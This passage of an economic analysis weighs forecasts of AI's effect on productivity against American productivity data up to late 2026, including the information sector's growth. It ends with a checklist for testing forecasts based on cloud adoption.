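Neither calculation is convincing as it stands. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early language models, and today's agents can do tasks that those models could not. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, he also expected smaller savings on complex tasks than on the easy ones in the experiments, and allowing for that gives his lower figure, 0.53%. *Scaling Laws* uses a productivity gain in place of the cost saving in the theorem. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much per hour, so the same work takes 64% less time. Using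 64% gives about 7% over the decade instead of 20%, or somewhat more if firms shift towards the tasks that have become cheaper. A gain of 7% is about 0.7 points a year, which is within the OECD's range.

The worked forecast reaches more than three times Acemoglu's ten-year total in three years. This may be partly because studies of whole firms include the benefits of reorganisation, which a sum over tasks leaves out. Selection may also contribute, since it can inflate the estimates from firms but does not arise in a randomised experiment on tasks.

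### American productivity up to late 2026

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The difference of 0.7 percentage points is close to the middle forecast for AI, but that does not by itself confirm the forecast.

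Productivity growth sped up too early for AI to explain it. The period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, but only 3.7% of firms used AI even that September. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

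Weak growth in hours worked is part of the explanation. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at only 0.1%. An economist quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributes the slow growth in hours to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing. AI could have contributed to the weak hiring, but few firms that use it report cutting jobs.

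Estimates of hours also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours in 2024 and 2025 while leaving output unchanged. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. A change of that size is weak evidence for an analyst looking for an effect of 0.8 percentage points.

AI is already raising demand, which is easily mistaken for a rise in productivity. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that building data centres was pushing up demand and inflation, and that productivity gains would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, Daly (2026) compared AI with electrification, which enthusiasts had expected AI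 to surpass, and found that productivity growth did not yet show gains on that scale.

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, is the best candidate for an early effect of AI. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has only 1.8% of employment, but its output per worker is about four times the national average, so it produces roughly 7% of output. Its extra 6 points of growth would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, nearly half of the gap between national growth that year and its average since 2010. The true contribution is probably somewhat smaller, because inflation-adjusted figures exaggerate the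 size of a sector whose prices have fallen.

However, the information sector sells AI as well as using it. A data centre that rents out more computing with the same staff raises its output per worker, even if its customers gain nothing. The worked forecast covers only the gains of firms that use AI, so the sector's growth cannot confirm it.

### A checklist for forecasts based on cloud

1. Do the cloud and AI figures come from matching survey questions? Ignoring the change in the Census Bureau's wording raises AI's apparent pace from 0.5 to about 0.7, and adoption in 2028 from 68% to 79%.

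2. Does the weighting of the adoption rate match its use? A higher starting rate can also lower the forecast. The Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of surveys includes one estimate of 78% of employment at the end of 2025. At a pace of 0.5, adoption would then rise by only 16 points in three years, compared with 36 points from a start of 32%.

3. How did the researchers deal with selection, and which firms does their estimate describe? German manufacturers that used the cloud produced 24% more per worker than those that did not, before any controls. Using 24% instead of 6% would raise the middle forecast from 2.3% to almost 11%.

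4. Does anything count twice? Common examples are adding a head start from cloud to AI's measured pace, treating sales taken from rivals as new output, and adding AI sellers' revenue to their customers' gains.

5. What observation would refute the forecast, and by when? In the worked example, firms with 56% of employment should be using AI by the end of 2027, under the present survey question. At cloud's pace the figure would be 39%, so anything below 45% would count against the middle case. Firms that adopted in 2026 should be producing about 7% more per worker by the end of 2028, once they have finished reorganising. If a study that follows the same firms over time finds less than 2%, the low value for the gain per adopter is the better one. National productivity growth is too variable to provide such a test.
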